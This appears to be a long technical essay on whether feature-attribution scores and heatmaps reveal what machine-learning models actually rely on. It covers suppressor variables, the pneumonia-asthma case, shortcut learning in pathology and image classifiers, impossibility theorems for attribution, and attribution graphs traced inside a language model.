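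Attribution methods give the suppressor a large score. For a patient with y = 1 and s = 2, the features are x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and the prediction is 1. Against a baseline of zero, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients both give x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of −2, so the suppressor's score is twice the size of the prediction. Interventional Shapley values are the same. If y and s follow normal distributions, conditional Shapley values are 1.25 and −0.25, so x₂'s score is smaller but still not zero. Shuffling x₂ across a large dataset raises the squared error from 0 to 2, while shuffling x₁ raises it to 4, so the suppressor's permutation importance is half that of the feature that carries all the information.

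*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for a similar two-class problem. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance all gave the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise in the two features was correlated. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice the size of the informative feature's. For example, if x₁ were y + 3s, the best predictor would be x₁ − 3x₂.

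The coefficient of −1 on x₂ is correct by the predictive standard, because any other value would leave some of s in the prediction. A feature can therefore have a large weight without being overweighted.

Under the shift standard, whether a feature is overweighted depends on the shift. Suppose the disturbance doubles in both features, so that its variance is 4. The predictor x₁ − x₂ still has no error, while the error of x₁/2 rises from 0.5 to 1.25, so dropping the suppressor x₂ would have made the model more fragile. Suppose instead that the instrument measuring x₂ breaks and returns unrelated noise with a variance of 1. The error of x₁ − x₂ rises to 2, which is worse than x₁/2 and worse than always guessing 0. An engineer who expects such failures has a good reason to shrink the coefficient on x₂, even though the original coefficient gives no error on the training data.

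The fairness standard can conflict with itself here, because forbidding a model to use group membership can bias its predictions. Let y be a job applicant's ability and x₁ an interviewer's rating. The interviewer adds a point for members of one group and subtracts one for members of the other, so s is 1 or −1, and x₂ records the group. The predictor x₁ − x₂ removes the interviewer's bias, so two equally able applicants from different groups receive the same prediction. If a rule forbids the model to use the group, the engineer has to drop x₂ and use x₁/2, which brings back the interviewer's bias and gives the same two applicants predictions one point apart.

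Haufe and colleagues raise this problem for hiring models in general. A nonzero weight on a protected attribute may mean that the model uses information in the attribute, or that it subtracts the attribute's effect on other features. An attribution score for the attribute alone can't show which. Reliance has the same limit. It measures what happens when x₂ changes and x₁ stays fixed, but a real change of group would also change the interviewer's rating, and the two effects would cancel.

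### Should a score leave suppressors out?

Some researchers think attribution methods should give suppressors no importance. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues turned this into a requirement for methods, the statistical association property, which a method satisfies if every feature it marks as important has such an association. They regard the property as necessary but not sufficient.

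Their argument depends on how people read the scores. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but a blood marker for it has a different normal level in each sex. An accurate model will use sex to adjust the marker reading. A clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

The 2021 paper tested the proposal on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels, with linear classifiers trained on 100 datasets of 1,000 images each. The class signal appeared in the two left corners and a distracting pattern in the two upper corners, so they overlapped in the upper left. The upper right corner contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the distraction from the upper left. LIME, LRP and permutation importance all highlighted the upper right corner. LRP and permutation importance scored it well above the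 lower left corner, which held the signal without the distraction. The most successful methods used information about how the features varied together in the data. One of them scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in the two-feature example gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Ablation tests, which check whether removing high-scoring features damages the predictions, would not have exposed the problem. Replacing x₂ with 0 in the predictor x₁ − x₂ raises the squared error from 0 to 1, so a high score for x₂ would pass. Haufe and colleagues count this as a failing of the tests, but one could equally say the tests are correct, because this model does need x₂.

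The main objection to the proposal is that a score faithful to the model should report everything the model relies on, including suppressors. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither aim is right in general. They compared interventional and conditional Shapley values on a credit-risk problem and a biological discovery problem, and found that a different version worked better for each. Haufe and colleagues also accept that users need different things. One of their examples is a developer who wants to delete unused features and so needs to know every feature the model uses. If that developer deleted x₂ because its score was 0, the predictions would get much worse.

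The association requirement also misses features that are informative only in combination, a weakness that *cc-Shapley* identifies in measures that look at one feature at a time. Suppose two genes each occur in half of all patients, independently of each other, and a disease occurs when a patient has exactly one of them. Half the carriers of either gene have the disease, and so do half the non-carriers, so neither gene is associated with the disease by itself. A method with the statistical association property would have to treat both genes as unimportant, even though together they determine the disease completely and a perfect model would use only them.

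For finding overweighted features, the objection is the stronger argument. Requiring an association with the label rules out a useful suppressor but admits grass, which is strongly associated with cows. It is more useful to have the score measure reliance and check the association separately. If a feature has a high score but no association with the label, the engineer should find out which other feature it corrects or combines with before removing it. This check will be less clear-cut on real data, since Wilming and colleagues, in their 2023 analysis, don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the label.

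Explanations that play down suppressors are still useful, particularly when the reader wants to learn about a disease rather than a model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) develops PatternLocal, a method for producing them. It starts from a local linear model, as LIME does, and uses the data to convert the coefficients into scores that give suppressors less credit.

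### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, US researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, which learned human-readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the case and repeats the analysis with a newer kind of model.

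The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team asked doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real and suggested intensive care as the reason. They added that people with asthma probably notice breathing problems sooner and get to hospital faster. No model could have inferred the role of intensive care from the data, because the features covered medical history, examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the care that followed.

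The 2015 study used records of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, with 46 features in each record. The researchers trained a model that adds up one term for each feature and one for each of ten pairs of features. Each term's value for a patient is its exact contribution to the risk score, relative to the average patient, so the disagreements between attribution methods don't arise. The model was slightly more accurate than the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability). The model also gave asthma a negative contribution to risk.

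By the predictive standard, the asthma term was not overweighted. The 4,352 patients in the test set had received the same kinds of care as those in the training set, so the term should have improved accuracy on both. By the shift standard, it was dangerous because using the model would have caused the shift. Hospitals would have sent some asthmatic patients home because of the prediction, and those patients would have missed the care that had made the prediction true. An ordinary test set can't reveal this problem. By the causal standard, the term was also overweighted, since asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia.

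The asthma term had the wrong sign as well as the wrong size, so "overweighted" is too mild a word for this error. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it would treat asthmatic patients like everyone else, but the researchers state that these patients have a much higher risk if they aren't hospitalised, so a weight of zero would still be too low by the causal standard. The right weight is hard to estimate from the data because the records mostly describe asthmatic patients who received prompt and aggressive care.

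The original team's neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team never used them on patients. It knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a neural network, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. The 2015 model gave this worry some support, because it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as signs of lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care. They presented this as something to investigate, since the model's terms alone couldn't confirm it.

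### Genetic markers in images of tumours

Researchers have trained neural networks to predict genetic markers from images of the thin tumour slices that pathologists examine under a microscope. *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a March 2026 statement from the University of Warwick, describes a study of such models published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The researchers analysed more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers and compared leading machine-learning approaches.

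In one example from the statement, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which a tumour fails to repair certain errors in its DNA. A network can therefore predict a BRAF mutation from the visible signs of MSI without detecting any effect of the mutation itself. To look for such dependence, the researchers measured performance within groups of similar patients, such as those with MSI-positive tumours or high-grade breast cancers. The university says accuracy "fell substantially" within these groups, though its statement doesn't give the size of the fall.

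A hypothetical example shows why this test works. Suppose 50 of 100 tumours have MSI, and 40 of those 50 have a BRAF mutation, compared with 5 of the 50 without MSI. A network that detects only MSI would predict the mutation with an AUC of about 0.85 across all 100 tumours. Among the 50 with MSI, it would give the 40 with the mutation the same score as the 10 without it, so its AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance. A heatmap might not reveal the problem, because the signs of MSI and any signs of the mutation could appear in the same tissue.

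A drop in accuracy within groups shows that some of the overall accuracy came from differences between the groups. Whether the model gives MSI too much weight still depends on the standard. By the predictive standard, using MSI is reasonable as long as MSI and the BRAF mutation occur together as often as they did in the training data. By the causal standard, the network has not detected the mutation it was built to detect. The shift standard depends on which patients the model will be used for. The MSI cue may help a laboratory that screens a similar mixture of tumours, but it is useless to a doctor who already knows that a tumour has MSI and wants to know about BRAF.

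The researchers also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, tumour grade, which pathologists already record. For certain tasks, the networks predicted markers with just over 80% accuracy, while grade alone gave around 75%, so the networks added roughly five percentage points. Their accuracy is therefore limited evidence that they detected marker-specific biology, though the comparison doesn't show which features they used.

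Testing within patient groups covers only the differences that someone has recorded. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of similar models, calls poor generalisation the central barrier and lists other causes of shift, including staining, scanners, image compression and tissue slice thickness. A network that passes a test within MSI-positive tumours could still rely too heavily on one laboratory's stain.

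## Whether a high score shows reliance

All four standards compare a network's reliance on a feature with some permitted amount, so an engineer applying one has to know how much the network relies on that feature. Many engineers judge this from a heatmap, where the brightest areas have the highest attribution scores. As the example of the two redundant marks showed, a network can rely on a feature that scores zero. The opposite error is just as important here, because a high score on a feature the network hardly uses would lead the engineer to repair something that works.

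### A photographer's tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reported the best-known success of this practice. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.) The researchers examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that turns the small patterns in an image into a long list of statistics and classifies the list. Both recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. When the researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the heatmap for the neural network highlighted the horse and its rider, while the one for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's tag.

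About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, carried such a tag, which was distinctive of horses. Nobody had noticed the tags among the 9,963 pictures. Test accuracy couldn't expose the problem, because the test pictures came from the same collection and the tag helped just as much on them.

The researchers then tested the suspicion by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but left the neural network's output virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". So the Fisher vector classifier, which is not a neural network, used the famous shortcut, while the neural network trained for the same task barely used the tag.

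Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with spectral relevance analysis. The procedure computes a heatmap for each picture of a class, links similar heatmaps, and looks for groups with few links between them. A person then only has to inspect examples from each group. For the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps of horse pictures, the procedure found four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

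The procedure also found a shortcut in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders, and on aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted these borders. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly.

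In both cases a heatmap suggested the shortcut and an edit to the pictures confirmed it. The edits would have shown reliance without any heatmap, but the heatmaps might not have been enough on their own. A tag is bright and sharp-edged, and a method that favoured such regions might highlight it for almost any classifier.

### A controlled retest with cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues tested that possibility in February 2026, in the watermark experiment that illustrated the shift standard. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the class-linked version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on each version, using five random splits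 of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on all three versions.

They measured performance by the AUC (also written AUROC), for which guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training pictures | AUC on class-linked test pictures | AUC on balanced test pictures | AUC on test pictures without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked marks | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
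| Balanced marks | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No marks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 confirms that the networks trained on class-linked marks had learned a shortcut. The networks trained on balanced marks performed about equally well everywhere. A method that detects shortcuts should therefore score the marked area clearly higher in the class-linked networks than in the balanced ones.

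Clark and colleagues computed heatmaps for each test picture with and without the watermark. They used Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, which is similar to the gradient but treats ReLU differently on the way back through the network. For each heatmap, they took the absolute values of the scores and divided the average inside the marked area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and, for all three kinds of network, about 2 with it. The networks trained without watermarks gave the highest ratios.

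The presence of a mark in the test picture accounted for 42% to 72% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method and on which networks the researchers compared. Whether a network had trained on class-linked or balanced marks accounted for only 2% or 3%. The class-linked networks did have consistently higher ratios, but the difference was so small that an engineer could hardly tell from one heatmap which kind of network had produced it.

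An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps. To test whether the scores followed edges or brightness, Clark and colleagues inverted the colour code, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones. This leaves the information in a picture unchanged, and networks trained on the inverted pictures performed just as well. But the mark now lowered the ratio with GradientSHAP and LRP's epsilon rule, while it still raised it with Deconvolution and the other LRP variant. The formulas suggest a reason for the reversal. The epsilon rule multiplies by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies by the pixel's distance from zero, so pixels coded as large numbers tend to get higher scores.

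A second experiment linked the class to the brightness of the whole picture, using 15,000 animal pictures and 15,000 vehicle pictures. This shortcut was stronger. The networks that learned it had an AUC of 0.97 on similar pictures and 0.64 on balanced ones. Even so, for every method except Deconvolution, the score for brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was and very little on the network's training.

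Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores depend mainly on conspicuous structure in the test picture and only slightly on what the network learned. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. The figure of 42% to 72% is partly what a correct method would produce, because a mark that is absent from a picture contributes nothing relative to an unmarked baseline, however much the network relies on that mark. The high ratios in the networks trained without marks may also be partly correct. Those networks' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when balanced marks appeared in the test pictures, so the unfamiliar mark affected their outputs.

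The small difference between class-linked and balanced networks is harder to dismiss. A balanced network might process the mark to cancel its effect on the fur underneath, as it would with a suppressor, and a high score would then reflect real use of the mark. But an engineer would still be wrong to conclude from that score that the network uses the mark as a shortcut.

Dropping the signs may have made the networks look more alike than they are. Suppose ten marked pixels each score +2 for "dog" in one network, while in another, five score +2 and five score −2. The mark adds 20 points to "dog" in the first network and nothing in the second, yet the average unsigned score is 2 in both. Sums of signed scores might have separated the class-linked networks from the balanced ones, but the ratio can't show whether they would.

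The retest also covers only one network design, with each method at its default settings, and two tasks with everyday photographs. Conspicuousness alone doesn't easily explain the horse result, because on the same pictures LRP highlighted the tag for the classifier that used it and the horse for the network that didn't. Part of that difference may come from LRP itself, which needs different rules for the two kinds of model. Even so, a watermark that stands out in a heatmap of unsigned scores is very weak evidence that the network learned it as a shortcut.

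### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

A heatmap that resembles the output of an edge filter may not depend on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, introduced a simple test for this, which replaces the network's trained parameters with random numbers and computes the heatmap again. If the heatmap stays much the same, it can't be evidence of anything the network learned. An edge filter fails because it never uses the parameters. Passing the test proves little, however, because a heatmap that changes when the parameters are randomized may still look the same for a network that relies on a watermark as for one that ignores it.

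Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made that harder comparison in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added an artificial shortcut to one class of training pictures: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the network switched to the class linked to it. They called a network "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10%.

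They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The ideal heatmap for a spurious network highlights only the shortcut. On hand X-rays with the tag, the similarity between the spurious networks' heatmaps and this ideal was 0.65 to 0.67 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation, another gradient-based method. So the methods could find a visible tag when the network used it and the picture contained it. The methods worked poorly for the blurred background, even when the person looking knew about it.

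The methods also gave false alarms. On the same tagged X-rays, the normal networks' heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to a heatmap that highlights only the tag. On the dog pictures, the gap between the two kinds of network almost disappeared, with scores of 0.71 to 0.88 for spurious networks and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. The plain gradient even gave normal networks a higher score (0.76) than spurious ones (0.71). These false alarms support the conclusion of Clark and colleagues, and in this study the researchers had checked directly that the tag rarely changed a normal network's answer.

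An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged pictures to inspect. On untagged hand X-rays, the heatmaps of spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal unknown shortcuts. The lower figures are weak similarities by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. But two networks trained from different random starting points can also have different heatmaps, and nothing in an untagged picture would suggest a tag to an engineer.

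The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a spurious shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Telling people about possible shortcuts beforehand changed neither median. The heatmaps may have made people somewhat more doubtful, but they didn't lead them to reject the defective classifier. The only group that rejected it had been told about the shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a network is to concepts the user names in advance.

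Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see in them. For each of three artificial shortcuts, they trained 100 networks to rely on it and 100 without it. They then trained a separate classifier to identify which group a network belonged to from a single heatmap, and tested it on new networks. Guessing would be right half the time. With Integrated Gradients heatmaps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on flat drawings of shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on rendered three-dimensional shapes. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was almost as accurate for pictures that lacked the shortcut and came from classes unrelated to it, whose heatmaps had no obvious sign that a person could use.

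Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measure. In a trial with made-up heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal heatmap. This is a problem for any rule of thumb about what counts as a weak or high score, though less so for comparisons between spurious and normal networks on the same pictures.

The two papers are compatible because the heatmaps contained information about the shortcut that the people looking at them couldn't use. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 140 networks whose dependence on that shortcut the researchers already knew, so an engineer facing an unknown shortcut couldn't build one.

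### What the impossibility theorems rule out

These experiments tested particular methods, so a better-designed score might do better. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that part of the trouble is unavoidable for a large family of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The journal *PNAS* published the work in 2024. The main theorem concerns an engineer who has the attribution scores for one input and wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed by up to some amount δ. It has five premises:

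- The method is complete, so the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baselines.
- The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that the method would give to its own function alone.
- Some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question. An all-black image usually does.
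- The network may be any member of a rich family, whose members can behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow a few straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- The engineer judges from the scores alone, and the judgement has to be reliable for every network in the family.

Under these premises, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. Suppose the engineer wants to detect networks that respond to the feature. Sensitivity is the probability of flagging a network that responds, and specificity is the probability of not flagging one that doesn't, each taken for the network where it is lowest. The theorem shows that the two add up to at most 1, which the engineer can get by ignoring the scores and flipping a coin (½ + ½).

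A network with a single feature illustrates the proof. Let f(w) be the network's output when a watermark has opacity w, which is 0.8 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Suppose the engineer asks what happens to the output if w changes by up to 0.1. Completeness requires the score to equal f(0.8) − f(0), but that difference doesn't determine how the output behaves between 0.7 and 0.9, because the function can rise and fall between the baseline and the photograph.

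| Network | Output as w increases from 0 | Score for w | Slope at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 0 to 1 at w = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| B | Rises steadily from 0 by 1.25 per unit | 1 | 1.25 |
| C | Rises from 0 to 1.5 at w = 0.6, then falls by 2.5 per unit | 1 | −2.5 |
| D | Falls from 1 to 0.2 at w = 0.4, then rises by 2 per unit | 0 | 2 |

The watermark scores 1 in networks A, B and C. Fading it slightly would leave A's output unchanged, lower B's and raise C's. The watermark scores 0 in network D, even though D's output is more sensitive to a slight fade than B's. ReLU networks can compute all four functions exactly. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because adding functions of other features to the output doesn't change the watermark's score. The horse example with two redundant marks resembles network A, since Integrated Gradients gave each mark ½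 even though fading either one changed nothing.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce networks like C and D. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem isn't rare. They prove that for one family of simple curves, axⁿ − x with a random a, the score's sign differs from the slope's between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted it about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no better than guessing on images. The image result is weak evidence about watermarks, because each feature was a single pixel, and a watermark covers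 many.

The premise about the baseline also limits what the theorem implies about watermarks. An engineer usually wants to know how the output would change if the watermark were removed, which is a question about the baseline. With a single feature, a complete method gives the exact change, which is a drop of 1 for A, B and C and no change for D. With several interacting features, the score can be misleading even about removal, as it was with the redundant marks.

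Bilodeau and colleagues also describe what remains possible. If the model is linear, all the methods they tested recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient is completely reliable if the change is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend changing the feature repeatedly and observing the output. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. Then n random changes of up to δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

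1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

This test gives no false alarms, because a network that ignores the feature never responds to changes in it. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five changes would detect the effect about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features the engineer has to vary together. For ten pixels and the same three values, the paper estimates that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs of the model.

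*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives a different limit for correlated features. If two features carry much the same information, training can produce equally accurate networks that differ in which feature they rely on. Faithful rankings must then differ between these networks. So even a sound score holds only for the network tested, and the engineer has to measure again after retraining.

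### Heatmaps of chest X-rays

In medicine, researchers often judge a heatmap by whether it highlights the place where a radiologist sees disease. A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad did this with four vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text, in work accepted by the medical imaging conference MICCAI for 2026. According to The New Indian Express, the team compared the models' heatmaps for thousands of public chest X-rays with regions that radiologists had identified, and asked two radiologists to rate the heatmaps. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped more with the identified regions, but the two radiologists rated MedGemma's higher. The researchers suggest that a broader heatmap can be more useful than a tight one because a radiologist may also need to see the area around a lesion to judge how far the disease extends.

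The team also found the heatmaps located disease less well when diagnostic information was removed. The principal investigator, Syed Faizan, said the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, the highlighted region would result from the diagnosis and couldn't explain it. The newspaper doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

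A heatmap can agree with a radiologist without showing what the model relied on. It may match the radiologist's outline of a lesion even though the model took its answer from the wording of the question. And a heatmap that highlights a hospital's tag, which a radiologist would ignore, may accurately show what a bad model relies on.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested reliance more directly by hiding one patch of the X-ray at a time and recording which patches changed the answer. It compared the results with maps of attention, the internal numbers that set how much each patch feeds into the model's next step. For the model LLaVA-RAD, the two correlated positively, but both sets of numbers were close to zero. Hiding patches had almost no effect, and the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the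 image* (2026) found that text-only models can be about as accurate as models that also receive the X-ray, because the name of a finding already makes some answers more likely. Only models that used the image reached the level of radiologists. A heatmap whose scores show only how a model divides its attention among the patches can't reveal that the model ignores the X-ray.

Medical images also contain many conspicuous objects. *Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes a model that sorts chest X-rays by severity, and reports how experts graded 116 of its attention heatmaps. The experts judged 54.3% clinically acceptable, but 26.7% missed the disease entirely, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other devices. The model might rely on these devices, which could be more common in very ill patients. Or the heatmaps might follow bright objects with sharp edges, as the watermark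 experiment suggests. Erasing the device from the X-ray and running the model again would help to decide between these explanations, which call for opposite responses.

### What changing the feature establishes

Erasing the device is an intervention, in which the engineer changes only that feature and observes the output. This measures reliance directly, while a heatmap estimates it in a way that depends on the method's formula. When Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto the Ferrari, the answer changed to "horse", which would be evidence of reliance even if LRP had never highlighted the tag. Adebayo and colleagues' switching rate applies the same test to a whole collection of pictures. It also shows the direction of the effect, which a heatmap of unsigned scores omits.

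An engineer has to think of a feature before changing it, and heatmaps are still useful for suggesting features. Nobody would have tested the blue borders of the aeroplane pictures if a group of heatmaps hadn't highlighted them. But this only works if the heatmap contains a visible clue and the person looking recognises it, which the participants in the 2022 study mostly failed to do.

A careless intervention can also mislead, because pasting something onto a photograph may disturb a network simply by making the picture look strange. A control can reveal this. Suppose an engineer adds the photographer's tag to 200 pictures of cars and the classifier calls 170 of them horses. If a grey rectangle of the same size in the same corner makes the classifier call only 4 of them horses, the tag is responsible for most of the effect. If the rectangle does so for 160, the classifier is reacting to almost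 any object in that corner. The engineer should also remove the tag from horse pictures, because a classifier may respond to an added tag and still recognise tagged horses by their shape.

Even a careful intervention doesn't show that the network learned the feature as a shortcut. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, networks trained without watermarks ranked cats and dogs less accurately once watermarks appeared. Their outputs depended on the mark even though it had predicted nothing in training, so an engineer searching the training pictures for mislabelled or unbalanced watermarks would have found none. The intervention also doesn't show how the feature acts inside the network, since the 170 cars would be classified as horses whether the tag acted through one neuron or thousands.

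## The steps inside the network

Changing a feature shows whether a network relies on it, but not how it affects the output. To find that out, an engineer has to trace a causal chain for a particular prediction, in which the input changes some intermediate features, those change others, and the last of them change the output. Each link is a claim about what would happen if someone changed one feature, so the engineer can test the links one at a time.

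### Testing a chain

The cow score from earlier shows what such tests look like. Suppose the network has an intermediate feature for farm scenes, with

farm = 2 × grass

cow score = shape + grass + farm.

Substituting the first line into the second gives 1 × shape + 3 × grass, so the scores for the input features are unchanged. A cow in a meadow still scores 4. Removing the grass lowers farm from 2 to 0, which confirms the link from grass to farm. Setting farm to 0 while the grass stays in the picture lowers the cow score from 4 to 2, which confirms the link from farm to the output. If the engineer removes the grass but holds farm at 2, the score falls to 3. Grass therefore contributes 2 of its 3 points through the farm feature and 1 directly.

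The engineer can also turn the feature on where it would normally be off. A cow on a beach scores 1, and setting farm to 2 raises the score to 3, which is enough for the label "cow" without any grass. Turning farm off everywhere would remove only two thirds of the network's reliance on grass.

### How an attribution graph is built

A real network doesn't come with a list of its intermediate features. Its neurons are a poor substitute, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic addressed this problem in language models. These models contain attention layers, which move information between the tokens of a text, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token with large sets of neurons. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of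 the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of the MLP layers with only a few features active at a time. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

Replacing the MLP neurons with these features gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. Even so, 50% agreement is far too low for the replacement model to substitute for the original.

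For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error terms that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others, at their values in the original model. The corrected model then matches the original's output exactly on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to an approximation of a curve that is exact at one point and drifts away from the curve elsewhere.

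With the attention patterns and some scaling steps fixed, the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is a simple product:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

Each edge is again activation × gradient, but the target is the input to another feature instead of the model's output. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. If three earlier features contribute 2, 1.5 and −0.5, the input is 3, and the feature becomes active if 3 is above its threshold. Drawing every active feature as a node, with these edges between them, gives an attribution graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the predicted token.

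The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain. The researchers then read examples of text that activate each feature, label it, and group similar features by hand, so the tidy diagrams in their papers depend partly on human judgement.

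### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have computed that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas. An attribution score for the word "Dallas" could not show which happened, because the word would matter in both cases.

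The graph contained a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". To test the links, the researchers pushed groups of features to negative values in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected a separate group that promotes naming a capital. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened that separate group but hardly affected the Texas features. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

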